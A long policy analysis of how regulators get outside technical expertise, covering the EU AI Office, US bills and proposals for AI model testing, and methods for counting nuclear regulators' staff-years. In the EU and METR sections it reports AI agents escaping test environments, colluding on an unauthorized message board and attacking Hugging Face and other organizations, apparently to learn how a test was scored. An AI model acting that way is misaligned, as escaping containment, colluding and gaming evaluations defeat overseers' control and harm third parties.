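- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society

The sixth was for software to test AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own.

Under the tender notice (the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*), the contractor would hold workshops with the AI Office on each of the five risks to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the danger would become unacceptable. It would then develop tests that only the Commission could use. This work would help the office prepare for evaluations, but the contractors would not decide whether a company had broken the law.

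The Commission does not appear to have publicized the winners or any finished work by December 2026. Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, but naming the winners would not reveal the questions, and outsiders need the names to check whether a contractor also works for an AI company.

The sum is small for the range of subjects. At an assumed 200,000 euros per staff-year, 9.08 million euros would pay for about 45 staff-years, or seven to eight per lot. IRSN provided the French nuclear regulator with 422 staff-years of support in 2024 alone.

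### About 40 people in the safety unit

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave these figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament who asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She added that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit in late July, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

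The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them when enforcement began. The Commission expected to add about 40 contract posts across the two units during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. An Associated Press report, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), described 38 additional people as part of a new team about to start work. If these are the same posts, many of the new staff had not yet arrived when the powers took effect.

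Even with them, the two units would have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The EU has the power to demand a model, but its technical team is much smaller than that of Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff but lacks that power.

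The rest of the AI Office does other work, some of which is meant to help the industry grow. Its page on the European Commission website lists a unit for excellence in AI and robotics alongside units for compliance and safety. The United States and Japan both eventually separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. The EU has so far kept the promotion and regulation of AI in the same office, so a count of all 140 employees would include people who work on promotion as well as people who work on regulation.

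### Questions to companies, but no known evaluation

The first serious test came almost at once, in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organizations during testing.

On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents as the first test of the new powers. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU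 AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

There is no public sign that the Commission had ordered an evaluation under Article 92 by early December. In November several research and advocacy groups urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market, which suggests they knew of no evaluation under way. They also argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

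One reason for caution is that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when the OpenAI models escaped. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that called this a murky area for enforcement, and lawyers have disagreed about how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission could probably still investigate the released versions. But if a model is most dangerous while its developer is testing it, the AI Office's strongest powers may apply too late.

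More staff would not settle that question, but they would help with the next step, which is evaluating frontier models. The AI Office can handle a document request with lawyers and a few specialists who can read the answers, but it has few people to spare who can run an evaluation.

### Too few evaluators without ties to developers

Some critics doubt that the Commission's way of buying expertise attracts the best experts. A procurement adviser argued in a forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, that firms with long experience of EU paperwork win such contracts by default, although they know little about AI. The adviser also runs a company that helps bidders, so the warning promoted the adviser's own business. The problem is still plausible, because a small research group may not want to spend weeks on a bid it will probably lose.

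The Commission can also lose access to expertise when contracts end. A company that builds a good cyberattack test for the Commission may have moved its engineers to other clients by the time the test needs updating, which for AI could be within months. Panel members serve for two years, and many of the AI Office's new posts are contract jobs. At IRSN, by contrast, engineers could spend a career on one type of reactor. The Commission could reduce this problem by drawing on its standing list of experts, if they are available.

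There are also few outside assessors. The think tank interface's *Position Statement* proposed making outside assessments of models the default, but because of this shortage it included an exemption for providers that could not find a qualified assessor within four weeks. It also called for the AI Office to accredit evaluators, so that companies would trust them with sensitive information.

The EU's rules make independent evaluators harder to find. Providers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks, and those that sign the code of practice accompanying the Act also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. This work gives evaluators experience with frontier models, but it also ties them to developers, which could disqualify them when the Commission needs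 someone independent. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer might leave the Commission with people who have never tested a frontier model with inside access.

The AI Office's main answer so far is a plan to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to 19 organizations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* argues that evaluators should be free from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The scores are meant for evaluators that companies hire, not for the Commission's own experts, but the office could use the same criteria for both. The office described its views as provisional.

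Scoring is probably better than a simple ban, because an evaluator with one small contract is less dependent than one that earns most of its income from a single developer. But scoring won't create new evaluators, and a company that chooses and pays its assessor can still favor the more agreeable of two assessors with good scores.

The AI Office is also considering evaluators who would work inside AI companies for long periods, with almost the same access as employees. It plans a workshop on the idea for January 2027, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* lists cooling-off periods, rotation of individual evaluators and their right to publish as possible topics. Germany's TÜV engineers also spent long periods inside the plants they checked, but the state authorities hired and paid them. An evaluator who spends a year inside an AI company at the company's expense would find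 it harder to stay independent, even if they had to move elsewhere afterward.

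## Proposals to use laboratories, contractors and universities for AI evaluation in the United States

The EU gave its AI Office legal powers before the office had enough staff to use them. The United States has many more specialists, but no federal law requires an AI company to let any of them test a model before release. Since 2025, members of Congress and policy groups have proposed assigning this testing to the national laboratories, defense research centers, private evaluators or a larger CAISI.

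Congress had apparently passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

### The Energy Department and its laboratories

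In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the system and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day.

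The program would run classified tests in which skilled attackers try to break a model's safeguards, and would give the developer a formal report. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains no budget and doesn't mention the national laboratories, but the Department of Energy would almost certainly use them. An earlier Senate bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, put their staff at more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers and cited their classified computers. Few of these people test AI models as their job. The laboratories are an obvious choice for questions about nuclear weapons, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill also covers harm to civil liberties, competition and the labor market, on which they have no special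 expertise.

The ban on release is also narrower than a licensing system. A developer would only have to take part and supply the material. The bill does not make release depend on the results, so a company could lawfully release a model that had done badly in every test.

When the senators introduced the bill, the White House was warning that regulation could slow innovation and help China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Hawley replied to that kind of argument in a press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), which described the risks as growing "unchecked and underreported". LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee.

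A milder proposal would have the Energy Department and NIST run shared testbeds. It appeared in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The laboratories, NIST, universities and companies would develop repeatable tests together, starting with security flaws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, the program would have to reimburse the laboratories unless the commerce secretary waived the requirement. Payment would give testers a firmer claim on the laboratories' time than they have under the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members lend their experts. But the summary gives no budget for the testbeds, and with a waiver, testers would again depend on the laboratories lending staff.

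Transformer reported in July 2026 that some members of the House Science Committee had discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, Defense or State Department. They worried that Commerce's main job, promoting economic growth, could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has more experience with classified work and national security, but it also has research partnerships with the leading AI companies, so moving CAISI there would probably replace one conflict of interest with another.

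### Defense research centers as assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps write the government's secret cyber tests and decides which models cross the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu argued that under this arrangement no outsider could catch a mistake that delayed a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

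Liu proposed four FFRDCs that work on defense and intelligence as independent assessors:

- the National Security Engineering Center, run by the nonprofit MITRE
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The agencies would write the tests, as they do now. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to one of the centers, and the developer would give that center access. The center's staff would run the tests on isolated computers and keep full logs. They would then report, for each standard, whether the model was above or below the threshold, or could not be placed. The NSA's director would still make the decision. The government already uses a similar system for cloud computing, in which outside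 assessors check a service and an official decides whether to accept the risk.

The plan would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, according to the full text in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. It would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually:

| Work | Staff-years |
|---|---|
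| Running 15 to 30 evaluations | 20–30 |
| Building and maintaining secure test systems | 12–18 |
| Writing reports | 6–10 |

Liu called these numbers hypothetical. Even the higher total is less than 1 percent of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the Defense Department to buy from its FFRDCs each year. The department should therefore be able to fit the work within that limit, though it may not find enough people who know frontier models.

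The centers' agreements restrict outside work, so AI companies can't win their favor with paid work. But the centers depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Liu conceded that the centers were "not perfectly insulated" but said the test records would at least come from outside the office that makes the decision. That is an improvement, but it would do little to reassure Anthropic after its dispute with the department.

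Another objection is that an extra assessor takes time, and the order allows the government at most 30 days with a model. Liu replied that the centers already have contracts, cleared staff and secure buildings. These resources should help once the system is running. But by the plan's estimate, about a third of the work would go into building and maintaining secure test systems, so the first evaluations would probably be slow.

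The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has criticized weak oversight of FFRDCs and contracts awarded without competition. Liu dismissed these as problems of cost and management that have little effect on the quality of the work, but an agency that supervises its contractor badly may also miss a flawed test.

The Defense Department could start under its existing agreements without a new law, but it would need funding. It does not appear to have taken up the idea. Developers would still choose whether to submit a model, and Liu hoped that an independent assessor would make them more willing to do so.

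### A new center for the Commerce Department

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a memo from the Federation, also proposed a new FFRDC for the Commerce Department. The center would develop ways to measure model capabilities, test models for security problems and advise on export controls. A small version with dozens of researchers would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the memo cited the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

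The main argument for a new center is that an FFRDC could pay more than the civil service. AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the maximum that most government employees can earn, and senior researchers five times as much or more. An FFRDC still couldn't match the companies, but it could offer the freedom to publish, and it would depend on researchers who value that freedom.

The Federation argued in this memo that existing centers do not meet the Commerce Department's needs, because the Software Engineering Institute works on defense and the department's only FFRDC works on cybersecurity. Liu's plan, by contrast, would use the Software Engineering Institute to test frontier models. The two proposals are compatible, because Liu wanted a narrow check on hacking ability and the Federation wanted a broad science of testing. But a center that is good at checking for hacking ability may not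 be ready to develop that broader science.

Recent FFRDCs took about 18 months to set up, and AI developers would replace their leading models several times in that period. The NRC's center in San Antonio shows that a regulator can develop its own independent experts this way, but that they need steady work. The memo proposes that CAISI oversee the new center, so CAISI would need to grow as well.

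### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

Private evaluators can already do difficult work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do, examined how the agents had behaved and reasoned. It published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August.

METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, so a company that secured only the answers would leave the agents with the same reason to break out.

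METR's investigation was quick and detailed, and it appeared when CAISI had apparently stopped publishing reports on American models. But METR has no legal power to demand a company's records. It could study the agents only because OpenAI let it, and OpenAI could refuse next time. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has given an evaluator everything relevant.

The break-in affected the debate in Congress. In August, Democratic Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to a bill that would give private evaluators a legal right of access (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

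### Verifiers with a federal license

That bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), grew out of the Great American AI Act. Under the June draft, CAISI would have licensed private "independent verification organizations", and every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire one. The draft met resistance because it would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing this, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House disliked strict requirements on companies in general, according to Axios's *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

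Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower, bipartisan FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would override state rules only on matters such as auditing and incident reports for frontier models. A new under secretary of commerce, rather than CAISI, would license the verifiers. Only the largest developers would need a verifier, meaning those that over three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Smaller frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending would need an ordinary auditor to check that they followed their own published safety rules.

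A licensed verifier would have a harder job, because it would judge whether those rules were good enough. The developer would have to open its records, systems and staff to the verifier, and the assessment would cover models that the developer used only internally. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it planned to fix, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. The developer would also have to publish a redacted version of the report.

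The under secretary could order an extra assessment after a serious incident, so the government could require an investigation of another break-in like the one at Hugging Face instead of relying on the company to invite one.

The developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay for it, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued that competition would reward good work because no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, but a developer may well want one known to be lenient. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, gave the better answer that the government could revoke a verifier's license if its work proved inadequate.

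The threat of losing a license would work best against obvious incompetence, because catastrophes are rare and a careless verifier could work for years before anyone found out. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Few organizations might want the job without this protection, but the protection would remove another reason to be careful.

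The bill would not require verifiers to hold security clearance to be licensed, so many could not judge whether a model had revealed part of a secret weapon design. They could subcontract specialized work but would remain responsible for the result.

King supported the bill but identified two loopholes. A company could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid the strictest rules if it had little revenue. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The under secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

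The system would also start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable verifier was licensed, the largest developers would have a year to hire one. If everyone used the full time allowed, the first report might arrive two years or more after the bill became law.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September 2026 the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, would not commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI bill, presumably this one, and said the vote might not happen until 2027 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). In that case, the bill would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

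### An auditor the developer can't choose

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal clearinghouse to keep AI companies from choosing their own auditors. It would accredit auditors, collect fees from the companies and assign an auditor to each job. A company would pay for the audit without knowing in advance who would do it. The fees would also help new auditors enter the market.

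Garcia and Siegel Singh wrote that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on the companies' own tests or on testers the companies choose. This is largely true of private evaluation, but it overlooks the work of CAISI and its British counterpart. Garcia and Siegel Singh preferred private auditors under government oversight, partly because they thought recent Supreme Court decisions had made federal agencies less independent. This reasoning also counts against their plan, because its clearinghouse would be a federal body that a president might try to control.

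The plan's main weakness is that its fees would be optional. A company that expected a hostile auditor could stay out, whereas EDF could not opt out of the French nuclear levy. An optional system would be easier to start and might attract companies that wanted a credible audit, but the least careful developers would probably be the last to join.

Others have suggested a pooled fund, which could pay for assessments but could not make developers cooperate. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would require assessors to have experience attacking models and good security of their own.

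The clearinghouse and the FRONTIER Act would work better together, because the act would require the largest developers to accept an audit and the clearinghouse would stop them from choosing the auditor. No bill seems to combine the two.

### Universities

None of the main bills would follow Singapore in making a university the government's AI tester. The most concrete proposal for universities concerns computing. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The program began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computers, data and software. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, feared that advanced AI research might otherwise take place only in private at large companies.

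More computing would help academics test models with published weights. The Federation estimated that serious evaluation needs millions of dollars' worth of computing a year, more than most university groups can afford but far less than training a frontier model costs. But the program would not give academics access to unreleased models, and only part of its computing would go to evaluation because it would support all kinds of AI research.

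Universities would find it harder to provide secrecy and speed. Many graduate students are foreign citizens who can't easily get a security clearance, and academics build their careers on publishing. A doctoral project also takes years, while the government may have access to a model for 30 days. Universities are better suited to inventing new kinds of tests than to running them on a deadline.

Some universities have dealt with the secrecy problem by running separate laboratories, such as Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, which have their own professional staff and secure buildings. The FRONTIER Act would also let a verifier hire a university group for one part of an assessment, such as a chemistry test. That group would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules, which could rule out laboratories with close ties to AI companies.

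### A larger CAISI

The simplest proposal is to give CAISI more money and a legal basis. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would do both, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for three years. It would also have allowed CAISI to collect fees from developers and verifiers and to pay experts above the normal federal scale.

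If CAISI spent nothing on computing, $20 million would pay for about 85 people and $100 million for about 425, using the estimate above of $235,000 per staff-year for the NRC. Either sum is a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for CAISI's duties and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also wanted more money but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. According to Transformer, a House rule limited what the committee could authorize. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. The cap could do more harm than the limited budget if it kept the center from hiring people who can judge other testers' work.

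A legal basis would make it harder for a president to abolish CAISI and might help it recruit. It would not by itself stop the White House from removing a director or holding back a report, and CAISI would still depend on voluntary agreements to test anything. The bill would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST or give it more authority.

In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework that would give the government a stronger role. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers followed the standards. The framework is a list of principles, not a bill.

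A committee aide suggested that government experts test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside groups could test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This division is sensible because weapons tests require secret knowledge, and METR has shown that an outside group can study runaway agents. But some cases fall under both kinds of testing. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents both escaped and carried out a cyberattack. Someone in the government would have to bring the two kinds of experts together.

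### How the options compare

| Who would test | Independence from developers | Security clearance | Access to unreleased models | Hiring | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | weakened by research partnerships | yes | compulsory under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill | large staff, but other work competes for it | program due within 90 days of a law |
| Defense FFRDCs | strong, but dependent on the Defense Department | yes | voluntary | better pay than the civil service | could start under existing agreements |
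| New Commerce Department FFRDC | strong | possible | not settled | better pay than the civil service | about 18 months to set up |
| Licensed verifiers | developer chooses the verifier | not required | compulsory for the largest developers | market pay | up to two years or more to a first report |
| Clearinghouse auditors | stronger, because developers can't choose | not settled | voluntary | market pay | new federal body needed first |
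| Universities | depends on each group's funding | rare | by agreement | academics keep their jobs | slow |
| Larger CAISI | no industry funding now, but needs developers' goodwill | can use classified facilities | voluntary | limited by federal pay rules and a cap | already testing |

The national laboratories and the defense centers are best suited to tests that involve secrets. Licensed verifiers would be best placed to see how a company manages its risks day to day. Expanding CAISI would be the quickest option, and a larger CAISI could also help the government judge what the other testers report.

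### Who would act on the result

These testers would achieve little if no agency could act on their findings. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence when the government restricted Anthropic's models, and more testers would not have changed that.

The stated purpose of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is to give Congress the data it needs to regulate, and the energy secretary would have to use the test results to propose licensing rules and other forms of oversight. Collecting evidence first is reasonable for a new technology, but Congress might take years to act on the proposals. Under Liu's plan, if a model were found to be dangerous, the only consequence would be the early access that its developer had already volunteered to give. Cantwell's framework leaves enforcement for later negotiations, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties.

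The FRONTIER Act is the most far-reaching of these proposals. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

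For less urgent problems, the developer would have to respond to the verifier's recommendations but could decline to follow them. The bill would fine a company for refusing access or failing to report, but not for rejecting advice. Its sponsors rely on publicity to persuade companies to follow the recommendations. That could work for a company worried about its reputation, although the published reports may omit trade secrets and security details.

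The emergency power would also put the commerce secretary in a difficult position, because stopping a leading model could cost its developer billions of dollars and waiting could lead to deaths. The secretary would have to consult the new under secretary but would not need that official's agreement. Someone in the department would need to understand the verifier's evidence well enough to tell a real emergency from a mistake, probably within days. The bill would create the under secretary's post but would not move CAISI's testers into that office.

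## How outside support should be counted when regulators are compared

Whether an outside expert adds to a regulator's capacity depends on who pays the expert's salary, who chooses the expert's tasks, how many other clients the expert has, and whether anyone who sees the findings can act on them. The main nuclear and AI cases differ on all of these points.

| Case | Who employs the experts | Who sets their tasks | Who else they serve | Is their time reserved? | Who can act on the findings |
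|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France until 2024 | IRSN, a public institute | ASN and IRSN, in a yearly protocol | ministries and the military regulator | yes, for part of the staff | ASN, or the government for the largest decisions |
| France since 2025 | the regulator, ASNR | ASNR's managers | research partners and paying customers | yes | ASNR, or the government for the largest decisions |
| Germany, states | TÜV inspection associations | state authorities | industry and car owners | yes, under framework agreements | state authorities |
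| Germany, federal level | GRS, a nonprofit company | the environment ministry and its offices | the waste company BGE and foreign clients | only for commissioned projects | the environment ministry, BASE and the states |
| NRC, national laboratories | contractors that run the laboratories | the NRC, in a statement of work | the Energy Department, other agencies and companies | only for paid tasks | the NRC |
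| NRC, San Antonio center | Southwest Research Institute | the NRC | other regulators | yes, under a long contract | the NRC |
| Japan before Fukushima | JNES, a public body | NISA and its ministry | no other major client | yes | NISA |
| South Korea, nuclear | KINS, a public institute | the law and the nuclear commission | foreign regulators | yes | the nuclear commission |
| CAISI, national laboratories | contractors that run the laboratories | CAISI and the other agencies on its taskforce | the Energy Department, the NRC and AI companies | no | AI developers, or other parts of the government |
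| Britain's AISI | the government | AISI's managers | other government bodies | yes | AI developers and ministers |
| EU AI Office, outside experts | universities, companies and research groups | the AI Office | other clients, within the independence rules | only for paid tasks | the European Commission |

These arrangements can be counted in four classes. Own staff are people the regulator employs, such as ASNR's assessors. Dedicated support is staff at another body, such as KINS, whose standing job is to work for the regulator. Purchased support is work that a regulator buys task by task from a laboratory, company or university. Access on request is expertise that a regulator may call on but has not reserved or paid for. The same classes work for a government testing office that is not a regulator, such as CAISI.

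The class of support depends on the arrangement, so one organization can provide different classes to different agencies. Sandia's accident codes count as purchased support for the NRC, but its specialists count only as access on request for CAISI. TÜV engineers are a borderline case because they have many other customers, but the time they owe the states under their framework agreements is closest to dedicated support.

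### Counting only the payroll

Most comparisons start with the regulator's own headcount because it is the easiest number to find, though even that can be hard to get. In 1987 a British member of parliament asked for the number of nuclear inspectors per reactor in Britain and six other European countries. The minister replied that about 80 British inspectors dealt with 41 power reactors, some still under construction, and five research reactors, which is a little under two inspectors per reactor. Foreign figures were available only "at disproportionate cost", according to *Nuclear Inspectors* in Hansard, the parliamentary record. Even with those figures, the ratio would probably have been misleading, because a count of West German inspectors would have left out the TÜV engineers.

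The 1998 comparison by the consultancy TD Martin & Associates had the same flaw. It implied that the NRC had far more staff per unit of nuclear power than foreign regulators did. The NRC answered in its *High-Level Waste Testimony* (1999) that other countries leave part of the work to research or support organizations, which may take direction from the regulator. Some American programs, such as reactor license renewal, had no formal equivalent abroad. The NRC told Congress that the gaps "are diminished significantly" once such differences are taken into account.

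The NRC was defending its budget and its testimony gave no adjusted figures, but its argument about method was sound. The French merger that created ASNR later showed how large the error can be. On payroll alone, the NRC's 2,809 staff-years in 2025 were 5.2 times ASN's last headcount but only 1.3 times ASNR's first year-end headcount.

The NRC also listed differences between regulators that no method of counting staff can correct for, such as how many companies they oversee, how standardized those companies' reactors are and how much the public takes part in regulation. A regulator with many different reactor designs needs more people even if it works efficiently.

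### Listing support bodies without counting their people

Some published comparisons mention outside bodies but not how much work they do. *A Comparison of International Regulatory Organizations and Licensing Procedures* (Bredimas and Nuttall, 2007) compares seven countries by the regulator's independence, its consultation of others, the openness of the process and the complexity of the law, but not by staffing. A version appeared in *Energy Policy* in 2008 as *An international comparison of regulatory organizations and licensing procedures*.

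One comparison of regulators found that French and especially German regulators consulted outside bodies extensively, that Japan involved few outside technical bodies, and that the NRC reviewed applications without involving any other agency. This may be right about formal consultation, but it would be badly wrong as a guide to who does the technical work. Japan's JNES was a single body, but it had about as many people as the nuclear side of the regulator it served. The American national laboratories had by then done most of the NRC's research and technical assistance for decades.

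A table in ASN's 2023 annual report compared the regulators of 16 countries by legal status and range of duties. It listed South Korea's nuclear commission but not KINS, where most of the country's regulatory experts work. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Governmental Authorities for Nuclear Activities in NEA Member and Select Partner Countries* (2024) has a better layout, with the regulator and its technical support organization in separate columns. Readers can see from it whose staff to count, but would still need to find out how much of the technical support staff's time goes to the regulator.

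Even the regulator's column can list more than one body. The European Commission (2022) noted that several bodies share the core regulatory powers in some member states. For Germany, the column would have to include the state authorities.

### Adding whole organizations together

Adding every employee of a support organization to the regulator's staff corrects the omission of outside support but usually overcounts it, as it would for IRSN. KINS has seconded staff to the United Arab Emirates' regulator and advised Jordan's, so not all of its experts are always working for South Korea.

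Counting a support organization's entire staff toward a regulator's capacity causes little error if the organization does little besides support that regulator, as JNES did. The error grows with the organization's size and the variety of its work. Adding the 40,000 or more scientists, engineers and researchers at the Energy Department's laboratories to the NRC would give it about 42,800 people, most of whom have never worked on a reactor license.

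### Turning spending into jobs

If nobody has published the hours, an analyst can start from the money. The political scientist Paul Light made the best-known estimates of this kind for the US government, measuring its "true size" by including people who work for it under contracts and grants. For the version in Brookings' *Pressure to Grow*, Eagle Eye Publishers estimated the number of contract and grant jobs from federal databases of these awards. Light added them to the official headcount, along with state and local jobs that federal mandates had created.

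Brookings' *The true size of government is nearing a record high* puts the federal workforce at about 10 million when Barack Obama became president, including soldiers, postal workers and contractors as well as civil servants.

Estimates like these depend heavily on the records used. When Eagle Eye updated its calculations with newer contract data, its earlier totals for 1990, 1993 and 1996 all rose. Government Executive's *New Analysis Counters Claim that Federal Workforce Grew in Recent Years* (2017) reported that Light called the count baffling and blamed a lack of transparency at the White House budget office.

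Light was also measuring something different, the true size of government, which includes cleaners on federal contracts. A comparison of regulators' technical capacity should count only people who can do safety work, such as checking a reactor's cooling system. Applying his method to a regulator's whole contract budget would count its cleaners and computer technicians as safety experts.

Using the wrong price for a staff-year can cause an even larger error. Truthout's *Guess What?* describes a report on federal contracting, which argues that salaries are a poor guide to what outside work costs the government and that the contractor's billing rate should be used instead. That rate has to cover managers, buildings and equipment as well as pay.

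Converting funding into staff-years also overstates staffing when the money covers more than labor. At an assumed 15 million yen per staff-year, the 20.7 billion yen that NISA passed to JNES in 2010 would pay for 1,380 people, more than three times as many as JNES employed.

### Counting the work task by task

The most careful method is to list the regulator's tasks and find out how many staff-years each one takes, regardless of who does the work. The NRC tried something like this in December 1998, when it asked foreign regulators for their figures. According to the list of documents in the NRC's library, the French replied with a short paper, the Japanese with 17 pages of answers and the British with a table. The NRC finished a 31-page comparison of the four countries' programs on February 2.

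Planners can use the same approach before a regulator exists. A country without nuclear power needs about 40 regulatory staff to license its first reactor and about 30 more when work on the second begins, according to *Staffing, Training, and Technical Support*, a paper on setting up a nuclear regulator. The paper recommends hiring at least five people a year. At that minimum rate, hiring the first 40 would take eight years, so a new regulator would probably need outside experts in the meantime.

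Task counts have two weaknesses. Regulators do the same task to different depths, so a country that checks an accident analysis with its own computer model will report more staff-years than one that only reads the operator's report. A critic could mistake the more thorough review for waste. Regulators also supply the figures themselves, and outsiders can rarely check their time records.

### A formula for staff-years

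A count that avoids most of these errors can be quite simple:

capacity = own staff + the sum, over all outside bodies, of (staff × share of their time spent for the regulator)

An institute with 200 experts who spend a quarter of their time on the regulator's work adds 50 staff-years. If the regulator also employs 100 people, its capacity is 150. When only the payments are known, the analyst can divide them by the full cost of a staff-year:

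outside staff-years = payment ÷ full cost of one staff-year

France is a rare case where the second formula can be tested, because ASN reported both the cost and the staff time of IRSN's support. In 2024 that support cost 88.4 million euros and took 422 staff-years, or about 209,000 euros per staff-year. An analyst who knew only the budget and assumed 200,000 euros per staff-year would have estimated 442 staff-years, close to the actual figure. Using GRS's revenue per employee, about 133,000 euros, would have given 664. Using a salary of 70,000 euros with no overhead would have given 1,263, three times the actual figure.

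The price should therefore come from the same organization or from one with similar facilities. If neither is available, it is better to report the result at both a low and a high price.

### France before the merger

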